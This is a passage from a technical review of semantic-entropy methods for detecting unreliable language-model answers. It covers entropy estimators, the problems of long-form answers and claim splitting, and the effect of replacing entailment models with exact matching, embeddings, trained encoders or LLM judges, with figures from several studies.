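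The two scores in the last column average a little above 0.7, as do the true values, but both scores are wrong. False splits add more to the unanimous question's score, which had no shortfall to cancel, than to the score that needed to be higher. The difference between the questions shrinks from 1.43 to about 1.1, so an average can look unbiased even when the scores separate the questions less.

Correcting only the sampling bias can make matters worse. The common corrections use the number of groups that contain a single answer, $f_1$, to estimate how much probability the sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate of the share it has covered is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The Chao–Shen estimator then reduces each group's share $\hat{p}_i$ by this factor and gives extra weight to groups that the sample could easily have missed:

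$$\hat{H}_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}.$$

A false split often creates a single-answer group, which this formula treats as evidence of unseen meanings. If one of ten matching answers splits off, the uncorrected score is 0.33 and the corrected score is 0.53, while the true value may be zero. The correction can also change the ranking of questions. If two of ten matching answers split off separately, the correction raises the score from 0.64 to 1.00. A question whose answers form two groups of five has no single-answer group, so its score stays at 0.69 and it now ranks as less uncertain than the question with ten matching answers.

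McCabe and colleagues found a real case of such overcorrection. On three questions, a Gemma model almost always gave the same answer, but a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten samples, and the correction greatly overestimated the number of unseen meanings. They did not attribute this to false splits, but the formula would treat a falsely separated answer the same way.

In the table above, correcting only the false splits makes the unanimous score right but lowers the other score from 1.29 to 1.20, further from the true 1.43. The wider gap between the scores helps the ranking, but a threshold chosen for the old scores would need to change.

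Better entropy estimates have so far improved the detection of wrong answers only a little. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, compared a new estimator with plain discrete semantic entropy on twelve combinations of model and dataset. The AUROC rose in nine and fell in three, with changes between −0.006 and +0.014. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, tested several estimators on simulated samples of ten and then on real answers from language models. In simulations with more than ten equally likely categories, their own estimator had an average error of 0.49, against 1.35 for the older James–Stein estimator. But on the real answers, five of the alternative estimators, including these two, had combined AUROCs within 0.0006 of each other, and all five did better than the plain discrete score.

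McCabe and Huang explain the small differences by noting that detection is a ranking task. Sample size is also a limit, because ten answers can form only 42 sets of group sizes, and an estimator that uses only those sizes just rescores the same 42 cases. It can't distinguish an answer left in its own group because its meaning differs from one left there because only its wording differs.

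## What goes wrong with long answers?

The answers discussed so far are mostly a phrase or a sentence long, but people also ask language models for biographies, explanations and reports. The usual way of grouping answers works poorly for these because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Researchers therefore split long answers into sentences or single claims. This gives a more useful score, but the extra steps introduce new errors, and some versions need hundreds of extra model calls per answer.

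### Every paragraph in its own group

The strict grouping rule puts two answers in the same group only if each supports everything in the other. Suppose ten sampled biographies of a scientist agree on nine facts, but each names a different prize as the tenth. No biography entails any other, so each forms its own group. Discrete semantic entropy is then $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, the highest score ten samples can produce. Ten biographies with no fact in common would also score 2.30. Averaging the entropy of each fact would instead give 0.23 for the first set and 2.30 for the second.

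Paragraphs can also differ without contradicting each other. If one biography covers a scientist's education and another covers her awards, neither entails the other, even if every sentence in both is true.

The problem grows quickly with length. If two answers match on each fact with probability 0.9, independently of the other facts, they match on all $k$ facts with probability $0.9^k$. That is 35% for ten facts and 0.5% for fifty. In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied biographies written by six language models. The biographies averaged 206 to 307 words and 36 to 52 facts, depending on the model. With fifty facts per answer, most sets of ten answers would contain no matching pair, and a single matching pair would lower the uncertainty score only from 2.30 to 2.16. The score would then be nearly the same for every question, so it couldn't separate reliable answers from unreliable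 ones.

Much of this effect appears in real biographies. Zhang and colleagues measured factuality with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into facts and checks each against Wikipedia. A good uncertainty score should have a strong negative correlation with factuality. For the number of groups, the correlation was only −0.08 with GPT-4 and −0.12 with GPT-3.5, although it was −0.53 with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

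Semantic entropy with token probabilities did better. On the three open models where it could be computed, its correlations were between −0.51 and −0.59, compared with −0.32 to −0.44 for entropy without grouping. Grouping could hardly have helped if every answer had been in its own group for every question, so the scores were probably not at their maximum for all questions.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with five later models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reversed the sign of semantic entropy to make it a confidence score, so a higher positive correlation with factuality is better. The correlation was 0.31 to 0.47 when they scored whole biographies, and 0.56 to 0.73 when they scored each claim and averaged the results.

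Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which some earlier methods rated long answers as unexpectedly similar to one another and gave low uncertainty to biographies with many errors. This probably happens with graded similarities, which can be high for any two texts about the same person. A strict yes-or-no rule instead separates nearly all long answers, but in both cases the uncertainty score varies too little between questions.

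### The effect in single sentences

The number of groups can rise with answer length even when answers are only a few words long. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to sample ten answers to each question from SQuAD, a general-knowledge dataset. The average length of the answers and the number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.83. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were still short, averaging 4.1 words across five datasets, compared with 4.9 for Phi-3-mini and 2.3 for the older Llama2-7B.

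When each sample is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is the same for every such question, and the version with token probabilities becomes entropy over individual strings. Nguyen and colleagues propose a score based on graded similarities instead of groups. Its AUROC on the SQuAD questions was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's, and its advantage was especially large when there were many groups.

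The correlation doesn't prove that length causes false splits. Models may write more when they are unsure, and difficult questions may call for longer answers, so some of the extra groups could reflect real disagreement. Length alone also doesn't determine whether the method works, since semantic entropy still did well on the sentence-length answers of Farquhar and colleagues, which were about 16 words long. Many of those sentences repeated the question around a short answer, and using GPT-3.5 for the comparison may also have helped. The number of separate facts in an answer probably matters more than its word count.

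### Classifiers trained on sentences

Long answers also cause trouble for the entailment model, which was trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. DeBERTa models usually accept at most 512 tokens, and two 250-word biographies come to roughly 670, so the software has to drop part of the text. If the answers disagree only in the dropped part, the classifier can't detect the disagreement and may wrongly merge them.

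Researchers had already encountered this mismatch when they used entailment models to check summaries. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed earlier poor results to using models trained on sentences to judge whole documents. They divided the documents into sentences, scored pairs of sentences and combined the scores. This raised balanced accuracy on six datasets by 5 points over earlier work, but only to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50%.

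Another approach is to train on longer texts. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built *DocNLI* by converting data from tasks such as summarization and question answering into entailment pairs. The premises are always documents, and the hypotheses range from single sentences to passages of hundreds of words. The dataset has over a million pairs, according to *R$^2$F* (2022), which also notes that few datasets and models existed for entailment between documents. Yin and colleagues report that a model trained on DocNLI also did well on popular sentence-level tests without further training.

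Even a perfect document-level classifier would not fix the grouping of long answers, because it would correctly classify two accurate biographies with different facts as not entailing each other. This may be one reason later work on uncertainty has mostly kept the sentence-trained classifiers and shortened their input.

*AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares one sentence at a time with another sampled answer. If that answer is too long, it is divided into overlapping windows, and the highest entailment score among them is used. This avoids losing text, but every extra window adds another chance of a mistaken match. If the classifier wrongly finds support in 2% of windows, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly find support in at least one of five windows about 10% of the time.

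Luo and colleagues also replaced their classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, with GPT-5, which can process far longer inputs. The correlation between uncertainty and factuality strengthened from −0.708 to −0.735 on biographies, and from −0.370 to −0.405 on LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics. With the much smaller DeBERTa-base, the correlations were −0.632 and −0.328. A better entailment model therefore helps, but these figures measure the whole method and don't show how accurately GPT-5 judges entailment between long texts.

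### Turning claims back into questions

Farquhar and colleagues solved the problem for biographies by turning each long answer into a series of short ones. They first considered generating each sentence again and comparing the versions. But a new sentence might describe the person's family where the original described a profession, and this would measure uncertainty about the order of the facts instead of the facts themselves. Their procedure has five steps:

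1. Have a language model list the factual claims in the biography, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, prompt a model twice for three questions that the claim might answer. The prompt includes the preceding text, rules out yes/no questions and forbids specific facts from the claim.
3. Ask the original model each of the six questions three times, again with the preceding text, and request as few words as possible.
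4. Group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and compute discrete semantic entropy.
5. Average the six entropies to get the score for the claim.

Including the original claim in step 4 helps detect questions the model has misunderstood. If all three new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the entropy is 0.56 instead of zero. With four texts, the entropy can only be 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39, so averaging over six questions also makes the score more precise.

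Errors in the later steps can still raise the score of a well-supported claim. If five questions produce full agreement and one badly written question produces four groups, the average is 0.23. If, for every question, the classifier fails to match the claim with three identical answers, the average is 0.56, although the model's answers never changed. The looser grouping rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for this experiment should make the second error less common.

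The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. GPT-4 often declined to answer the new questions. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum.

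Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the newly sampled answers. When the system rejected up to about 20% of claims, discrete semantic entropy also gave the best accuracy on the rest. Beyond that point, asking GPT-4 after showing it the sampled answers was slightly better.

This evidence is encouraging, but the test was small. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.09 even if the claims were independent, and claims from the same biography probably aren't. The biographies were also short, averaging 442 characters and about seven claims. Each claim needs two calls to write questions and 18 to answer them, so a typical biography needs about 140 calls, and one with 50 claims would need 1,000. *SeSE* (2025), which uses the procedure as a baseline,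 notes that more sampling further increases the computation required.

Bouchard and colleagues ran a much larger test of the idea, using 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They wrote one question per claim, sampled an original answer and five more, and tried several ways of comparing them. The best AUROC for each model was 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the other topics. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.63 overall. Asking for a confidence rating did better in most cases.

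They trace the weak results largely to the questions. In their example, the claim is "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model could know all of this and still answer differently each time. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer but gives it away. A question about her full list of professions would avoid both problems, but it requires a longer claim.

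The result shows that the method depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the entailment model, since even a perfect one would put "comedian" and "writer" in separate groups. It doesn't refute the original experiment, because Farquhar and colleagues asked six questions per claim and used broader claims.

Scores based on token probabilities become less effective as answers get longer, so *IUQ* (2026) also computes entropy from the token probabilities of short answers to questions about each claim. That part of the score doesn't require comparing meanings, but it still relies on well-written questions.

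### Checking claims against other answers

A simpler approach samples several long answers to the original prompt, takes one sentence or claim from the answer under review, and checks how many of the sampled answers support it. Entailment only needs to hold from the full answer to the claim, so other facts in the full answer don't count against the claim. If nine out of ten facts appear in every answer, those nine get high confidence scores and only the tenth gets a low one.

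LUQ, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, does this for sentences. For each sentence and each other answer, it computes

$$\text{support} = \frac{p_e}{p_e + p_c},$$

where $p_e$ and $p_c$ are the classifier's probabilities of entailment and contradiction. It averages support over the sentences and the other answers, and subtracts the result from one. To score a prompt as a whole, it repeats this for every sampled answer. The correlation with the factuality of biographies ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

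Leaving out the neutral probability is a questionable choice. If a sentence's probabilities are 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral, the formula gives a support of 0.67, although the other answer has almost nothing to do with the sentence. Bouchard and colleagues found that $p_e$ alone detected false claims better for all five models on both sets of prompts.

Two variants of LUQ use shorter texts. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with every sentence in the other answer and keeps the highest score, while LUQ-Atomic splits the answer being evaluated into single facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, LUQ-Pair strengthened the correlation by 0.01 to 0.03 and LUQ-Atomic by 0.02 to 0.06. They caution that LUQ-Atomic may have an unfair advantage because it and FActScore both use ChatGPT to split the text.

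Bouchard and colleagues found no such benefit from shorter premises. When they compared sentences by entailment probability on biographies, using the whole answer as the premise gave an AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than using the best-matching sentence. On the other topics, the two methods performed about equally. Support for one sentence may be spread over several sentences in another answer, which would explain the result. Their answers were also shorter. Llama-4's biographies, for example, averaged about five sentences, so they probably stayed well within the classifier's input limit.

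Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, use the relations among claims as well as the amount of support for each. They split several answers into claims and merge the duplicates. They then draw a graph with a link between an answer and a claim whenever a language model judges that the answer entails the claim. Counting a claim's links gives the number of answers that support it. Their preferred score is closeness centrality, which in its basic form is

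$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of answers and claims in the graph and $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $v$ and $u$. Suppose two claims each appear in two answers out of five. The first claim's answers also contain facts that most of the others share, while the second claim's answers contain mostly unusual ones. A simple count treats the claims as equally reliable, but closeness favors the first because its paths to the rest of the graph are shorter.

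Jiang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.8% over existing methods in the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a score separates true claims from false ones. But in the later comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, the best graph score's AUROC was never more than 0.01 above that of simple claim support. The table gives the range across their five models, using the best variant of each method for each model. The last two columns apply their formulas for the computation required to an answer with 25 claims, using their sample sizes.

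| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, other topics | Extra model calls | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each claim in ten other answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | about 750 |
| One new question per claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |

Simple support is the best choice unless a very small gain justifies nearly three times as many model calls. Five sampled answers worked almost as well as ten, and using five would further reduce the number of calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each claim's correctness by comparing it with Wikipedia. GPT-4o agreed with 89% to 92% of these labels in a check of 400 sampled claims from each of four models, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between simple support and the question-based method.

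Support doesn't distinguish an omitted fact from a disputed one, a problem the questions were designed to avoid. A true but minor detail may appear in only one answer out of ten and get low confidence, even if the model would state it correctly whenever asked. Bouchard and colleagues tried counting the answers that don't contradict the claim instead, and the AUROC on biographies fell from 0.72–0.79 to 0.63–0.73. Omissions thus seem to be informative, perhaps because models tend to repeat well-known facts and vary the details they invent.

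### Neutral sentences and topics

Luo and colleagues try to separate unimportant omissions from real doubt. In their experiments, 40% to 70% of sentences were neutral with respect to the other answers. Their method, AGSC, measures the gap between a neutral sentence's average entailment and contradiction probabilities. If the gap is above 0.1, AGSC splits the sentence into facts and scores each one. Otherwise, it leaves the sentence out. This sharply reduces the number of sentences that need splitting, and the whole process takes about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic.

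On GPT-4.1-mini biographies, AGSC's correlation with factuality was −0.708, compared with −0.572 for LUQ-Atomic. Its advantage was smaller on LongFact (−0.370 against −0.327) and disappeared with Llama3-70B (−0.175, against −0.178 for LUQ-Pair).

Leaving out neutral sentences is risky if the aim is to find individual errors. An invented detail that appears in only one answer is likely to be neutral with respect to all the others, so AGSC may skip the sentence that needs a warning. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in medical or legal text, where the classifier may not recognise a contradiction. A good correlation for whole answers could hide the problem, because a method can achieve it without locating the errors.

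AGSC also assigns sentences to topics and weights them, with the aim of reducing the influence of minor topics. The printed formulas don't achieve this. Let $\gamma_{h,k}$ be the degree to which sentence or fact $h$ belongs to topic $k$, with the degrees for each $h$ adding up to one, and let $M_k = \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}$. The final score is

$$U = \sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j} \cdot \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\, U(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_h U(h),$$

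where $n$ is the number of sentences and facts scored. The weights cancel, leaving a plain average that doesn't depend on the topics. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the topics weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.370 to −0.204. Either their software differs from the formulas or the comparison changed something else, so it is unclear what produced this part of the gain.

### Errors and costs of splitting

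Language models split text into claims quite accurately. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand and found that one misrepresented its answer and three claims had been left out. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split in their smaller dataset. Wright and colleagues, who split answers from 27 models, faced more of a trade-off between the quality of claims and how many were missed. According to an LLM judge, the prompt they chose produced claims with an average quality of 4.69 out of 5 but missed about 0.25 relevant claims per three-sentence passage. Another prompt had a quality of 4.58 and missed only 0.06. A missing claim gets no uncertainty score, so the second prompt might be better for a system meant to warn readers.

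Lost context was more common than misrepresentation. Thirteen of the 410 claims (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text. A claim such as "He received it the following year" could match sentences about different people and prizes, or match nothing. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem by including the preceding text when they write and ask questions. But if that text contains an error, the new answers may all build on it and agree with one another, making a false claim look certain.

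Claims resemble the sentences in MultiNLI more than paragraphs do, so entailment models should handle them better. The models still make mistakes, and Wright and colleagues found that their groups left out many claims that belonged in them. Averaging limits the damage from isolated mistakes. If 5% of judgments are wrong, an answer with 25 claims and ten comparison answers will contain about 12 wrong judgments, but each changes the confidence in one claim by at most 0.1. Repeated mistakes do more harm. For example, if the classifier never matches two ways of writing a date, a correct date could appear unsupported by most of the other answers.

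Despite these drawbacks, a system can remove doubtful claims and keep the rest of the answer. When Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lowest-confidence half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. However, a reader who sees only the shortened biography can't tell where the model was unsure.

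## Do other ways of comparing answers give better uncertainty scores?

Splitting a long answer into claims gives an entailment model easier texts to compare. Researchers have also tried replacing the entailment model with tools ranging from string matching to neural networks trained for the purpose, and their results look contradictory. One replacement raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726. Another left it roughly unchanged, and on short trivia answers plain string matching did slightly better than entailment. The results probably differ largely because the experiments compared different forms of answers.

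### Exact matching

The simplest method groups two answers together if their text is identical, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It takes almost no compute and never merges "Paris" with "Rome". But it separates "Yale" from "Yale University", so it suits only answers in a fixed form. Answers to arithmetic and multiple-choice questions nearly have one, because there are few ways to write a number or a letter.

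*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested what an entailment model adds to exact matching. Eight models answered 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and the prompt asked for an answer on one line and a confidence rating on the next. Two answers first counted as matching only if their simplified strings were equal. The test was then repeated with answers also counted as matching if a small entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-small, judged that each entailed the other. Adding the entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 0.011 to 0.026. For discrete semantic entropy with five samples, the AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.808.

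The entailment model merged 9,812 pairs of answers. Chejarla checked a random 200 of them and found 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of different names from TriviaQA, such as "Bagpuss" and "Casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi". A classifier that relied on word overlap would make merges like these, because both answers come with the same question. Because one person rated only 200 pairs, the true share of wrong merges could easily be 5% or 12%.

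Oddly, adding mostly correct matches made detection worse. A few false merges may hurt detection more than many false splits, and false splits can even help if models vary their wording more when they are wrong. Grading could also contribute, because the experiment graded answers against lists of accepted names. An unusual wording could therefore count as both a disagreement and a mistake, which would favor exact matching. Chejarla did not test how the wrong merges affected each method, and expects that a larger entailment model would avoid most of them.

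Drawing some of the samples from a second model mattered more in the same study, raising the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.017 to 0.040 across six tasks. When a model's main answer was wrong, a new sample from the same model repeated the mistake 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, while a model from a different family repeated it 19% to 44% of the time.

### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder runs only once per answer, turning it into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answers are. But general-purpose encoders measure overall similarity, and answers to the same question share a topic and often most of their words, so they can score as similar even when their meanings differ.

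This explains the average similarity of 0.91 that Hoche and colleagues found for contradictory answers. They made 1,000 such pairs by having a language model replace the key fact in a correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "Alfred Wallace" for "Charles Darwin" in a sentence about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The same encoder gave an average similarity of only 0.36 to pairs that agreed but differed in form, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris". A cut-off low enough to group most of the agreeing pairs would therefore also group contradictory answers like the Darwin and Wallace pair.

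Vectors from inside the answering model have a similar weakness. Hoche and colleagues found 491 questions with a right and a wrong answer that ended in the same four words, like "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". They compared the vectors at the last word of each answer, and the average similarity was 0.87. The vector at the last word seems to reflect the shared ending more than the name at the start.

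Embeddings can still work if all the answers have a similar form, because a strict cut-off can then separate the two names without separating paraphrases. But the cut-off is hard to choose. In tests by McCabe and colleagues, tripling the clustering radius reduced agreement with a human annotator from 0.71 to 0.27 on one measure.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* tries to choose the number of groups automatically. It builds each group around a *medoid*, the sampled answer nearest to the middle of the group, and tests every number of groups from two to ten. It rejects groupings whose answers lie too far from their medoids, and favors compact, widely separated groups among the rest. On five question-answering datasets and four models with about seven billion parameters, the paper reports competitive results and only limited losses compared with entailment clustering. Users can read the medoids to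 see what each group stands for.

Two features of the method weaken this result. For every combination of model and dataset, the researchers searched 450 pairs of settings and kept the one with the best AUROC. This requires knowing which answers are correct, which ordinary semantic entropy does not. The search also starts at two groups, so all the answers can share one group only if their vectors are practically identical. If a model generates "Paris" nine times and "It's Paris" once, the method would therefore split the answers into two groups even though they mean the same thing, although token probabilities may keep the resulting score low.

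### Keeping the probabilities

Semantic entropy reduces each comparison to yes or no, so an entailment probability of 0.49 can have the same effect as one of 0.01. *Graded scores* use the number itself. Kernel language entropy treats the answers as points in a network and uses the entailment probability between answers $i$ and $j$ as the strength $W_{ij}$ of the link between them. It then computes

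$$L = D - W, \qquad K = e^{-tL},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each answer's links. The matrix $K$ describes how heat would spread through the network in time $t$, with strongly linked answers sharing most of their heat. After rescaling $K$ so that its diagonal sums to one, the method takes the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$U = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

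A second version replaces the exponential with the Matérn kernel. In the exponential version with $t = 0.3$, the value that Hoche and colleagues used, the scale runs from 0.32 for twenty answers that match perfectly to 3.00 for twenty answers with no links.

Spectral scores are simpler because they apply the same entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, divided by the number of answers. Suppose five sampled answers name Paris and five name Rome, with identical wording within each group, and the similarity between the two wordings is $s$. The two nonzero eigenvalues are then $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The score is 0.69 when $s$ is zero, the same as semantic entropy, but it falls to 0.18 when $s$ is 0.91, which suggests fairly low uncertainty even though the answers are still evenly divided between two cities. The score falls more for questions whose answers share more words,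 and this can change how questions rank by uncertainty.

Graded scores are most useful when a match is doubtful. If nine answers are identical and the tenth has a similarity of 0.8 to them, a yes-or-no rule produces a score of either 0 or 0.33, while the spectral score is 0.15. A borderline judgment therefore has a smaller effect on the graded score. But when the comparison model is confidently wrong, the graded score is wrong too.

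### A comparison model trained on sampled answers

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare answers to a question and substituted it into existing uncertainty scores. They started from sentence-t5-large, the general-purpose encoder that gave contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, and changed its input to the question followed by one answer.

For training data, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 questions from NQ-Open ten times. An LLM judge marked every answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one, and drew triplets from these, each containing two right answers $a$ and $b$ and a wrong answer $w$ to the same question. Training minimized

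$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,w) - s(a,b) + 0.2\big),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The loss is zero once the two right answers are more similar than the right and the wrong one by at least 0.2. If a full sentence about Paris has a similarity of 0.36 to "Paris" and 0.91 to the same sentence about Madrid, the loss is 0.75, so the encoder has to change a lot. Since the wrong answer often shares most of its wording with the right one, the encoder can reduce the loss only by giving more weight to the words that differ.

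As intended, the training lowered the average similarity of contradictory pairs from 0.91 to 0.45 and raised the average similarity between full sentences and bare reference answers from 0.36 to 0.57. The encoder averaged 0.80 on pairs of the shortest and longest correct answers, for which an entailment model had averaged 0.29. The averages of 0.45 and 0.57 are close to the 0.5 cut-off that Hoche and colleagues used for grouping, so the encoder probably still makes both false merges and false splits.

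The main experiment tested three language models on three text datasets and three vision-language models on three datasets of questions about images, for 18 combinations. None of these models or datasets was used to train the encoder. Each model answered every question 20 times, with no instruction about length. The researchers then computed seven published scores, first with their usual comparison and then with the trained encoder. One of these scores, token entropy, measures the model's uncertainty about each word of a single answer and doesn't compare answers. For that score, the researchers used the encoder's vectors to weight each word.

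| Score | Usual comparison | AUROC | AUROC with the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entailment, yes or no | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entailment, yes or no | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | Entailment probability | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, Matérn kernel | Entailment probability | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Spectral score | Vectors inside the answering model | 0.635 | 0.759 |
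| Spectral score | General-purpose sentence encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons, which covered seven scores on 18 combinations. Three of the six losses were for token entropy on HotpotQA, and the other three were for kernel language entropy on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images. The 120 include improvements of any size. On ADVQA, for example, semantic entropy gained less than 0.01 for two of the three models, well within the margin of error. The comparisons also reuse the same 18 sets of answers, so they are not independent. Even so, the average gains are too large and widespread to be due to chance.

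The encoder needs 20 runs to compare 20 answers, while an entailment model may need up to 380. Using the encoder cut the time per question from 1.1–1.2 seconds to 0.03–0.04 seconds, a speedup of about 30 times. These times exclude generating the 20 answers, which both approaches require, so the full procedure speeds up by much less.

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison step, not the scoring step, limits these methods. The table mostly supports them. The AUROCs of the four scores that used entailment ranged from 0.610 to 0.682 with their usual comparison and from 0.724 to 0.756 with the encoder, so the choice of score mattered less once the comparison improved. But moving from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy with the same entailment model still raised the AUROC by about 0.07, around three fifths of the gain from replacing the entailment model and keeping semantic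 entropy. Someone who already runs an entailment model could therefore get a good part of the benefit by keeping its probabilities.

The gain also varied greatly by dataset, as the figures for semantic entropy show.

| Dataset | Type of question | Entailment | Trained encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | About an image | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.029 |
| OKVQA | About an image | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.090 |
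| VizWiz | About an image | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| HotpotQA | Text | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.051 |
| TriviaQA | Text | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.263 |
| WebQuestions | Text | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.231 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions account for about 70% of the average gain. Without them, the gain would be 0.050 instead of 0.116. The entailment version was close to useless on these two datasets. With Phi-3.5-mini as the answering model, the entailment version's AUROC on WebQuestions was 0.436, so right answers tended to get higher uncertainty than wrong ones. False splits could cause this if the model adds more detail to answers it gets right.

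The cut-off for grouping also has a large effect. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751. Hoche and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results because choosing the best value on the test data would have been unfair to the other methods. The choice of starting encoder mattered little by comparison, since the six they tried ended up within 0.009 of one another.

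### What the correctness labels contribute

Semantic entropy is attractive partly because it needs no examples of right and wrong answers. The trained encoder needs them, though only during training, so part of its advantage could come from the extra supervision. The experiment doesn't compare it with another method trained on the same labels, such as a classifier that predicts correctness directly. Entailment models also learn from labels, including almost 400,000 from MultiNLI, but those labels are for a different task.

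The labels seem essential to the method. The spectral score had an AUROC of 0.679 before training. Training with wrong answers taken from other questions raised it to 0.705, and using wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Training with right answers alone lowered it to 0.650. Most of the gain therefore comes from contrasting right and wrong answers to the same question. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered the AUROC by only 0.017.

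A more serious worry is that the encoder may learn which answers are true. Training always draws right answers together but never draws together two wrong answers that agree. An encoder that had learned some facts could reduce its loss by clustering the true answers and scattering all others. If a model then repeated one mistake in several wordings, its answers would be scattered and get a high uncertainty score. This would improve the AUROC, but the score would depend on whether the answers were true instead of whether they meant the same thing, and it might fail on topics where the encoder had not learned the facts.

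Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns equivalence, because the loss depends only on similarities between answers. Their evidence is one example, in which two wordings of "The capital of France is Madrid" have a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two wordings of the true statement. One pair isn't enough to establish this. The results on images are more helpful, because the encoder receives the question but not the picture, so it often can't determine the right answer. The average gain was 0.050 on images, compared with 0.182 on text. Learning to compare answers therefore probably explains some of the improvement, and knowledge of facts could explain part of the difference between text and images. The form of the answers could also explain part of that difference, since the gain on HotpotQA, a text dataset, was only 0.051.

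A direct test would be to collect wrong answers, have people mark which ones agree with each other, and check whether the encoder groups them as reliably as it groups right answers. Another test would be to train an encoder on pairs of answers that a judge had labeled as equivalent or different, without considering whether the answers were true.

The labels also rest on the assumption that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This helps with dates, because "1998" and "1 October 1998" can both count as right, which teaches the encoder to group them together. But a question like "Name a continent" has several right answers, and training on such questions would teach the encoder to group Africa with Asia. The method works best for questions with a single answer.

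### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, and in the test by McCabe and colleagues, one matched a person's grouping of the answers about as well as an entailment model did. The main drawback is the number of calls to the judge, since ten answers that all differ in meaning require at least 45.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses a procedure that needs fewer model calls. The judge reads one answer at a time, along with short labels for the existing groups, and either picks a label or writes a new one. Sixteen answers need only 16 calls, but a poorly chosen early label can affect every later decision.

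The paper measures confidence in an answer by the share of samples in that answer's group. On 1,500 factual questions from SimpleQA, this measure had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for the model's stated confidence and 0.596 for the probability it gave that its answer was true. With six other models and only 200 questions, the grouping method's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. The experiment did not include an entailment model, so it shows that a judge's groups can be useful but not that they are better than an entailment model's.

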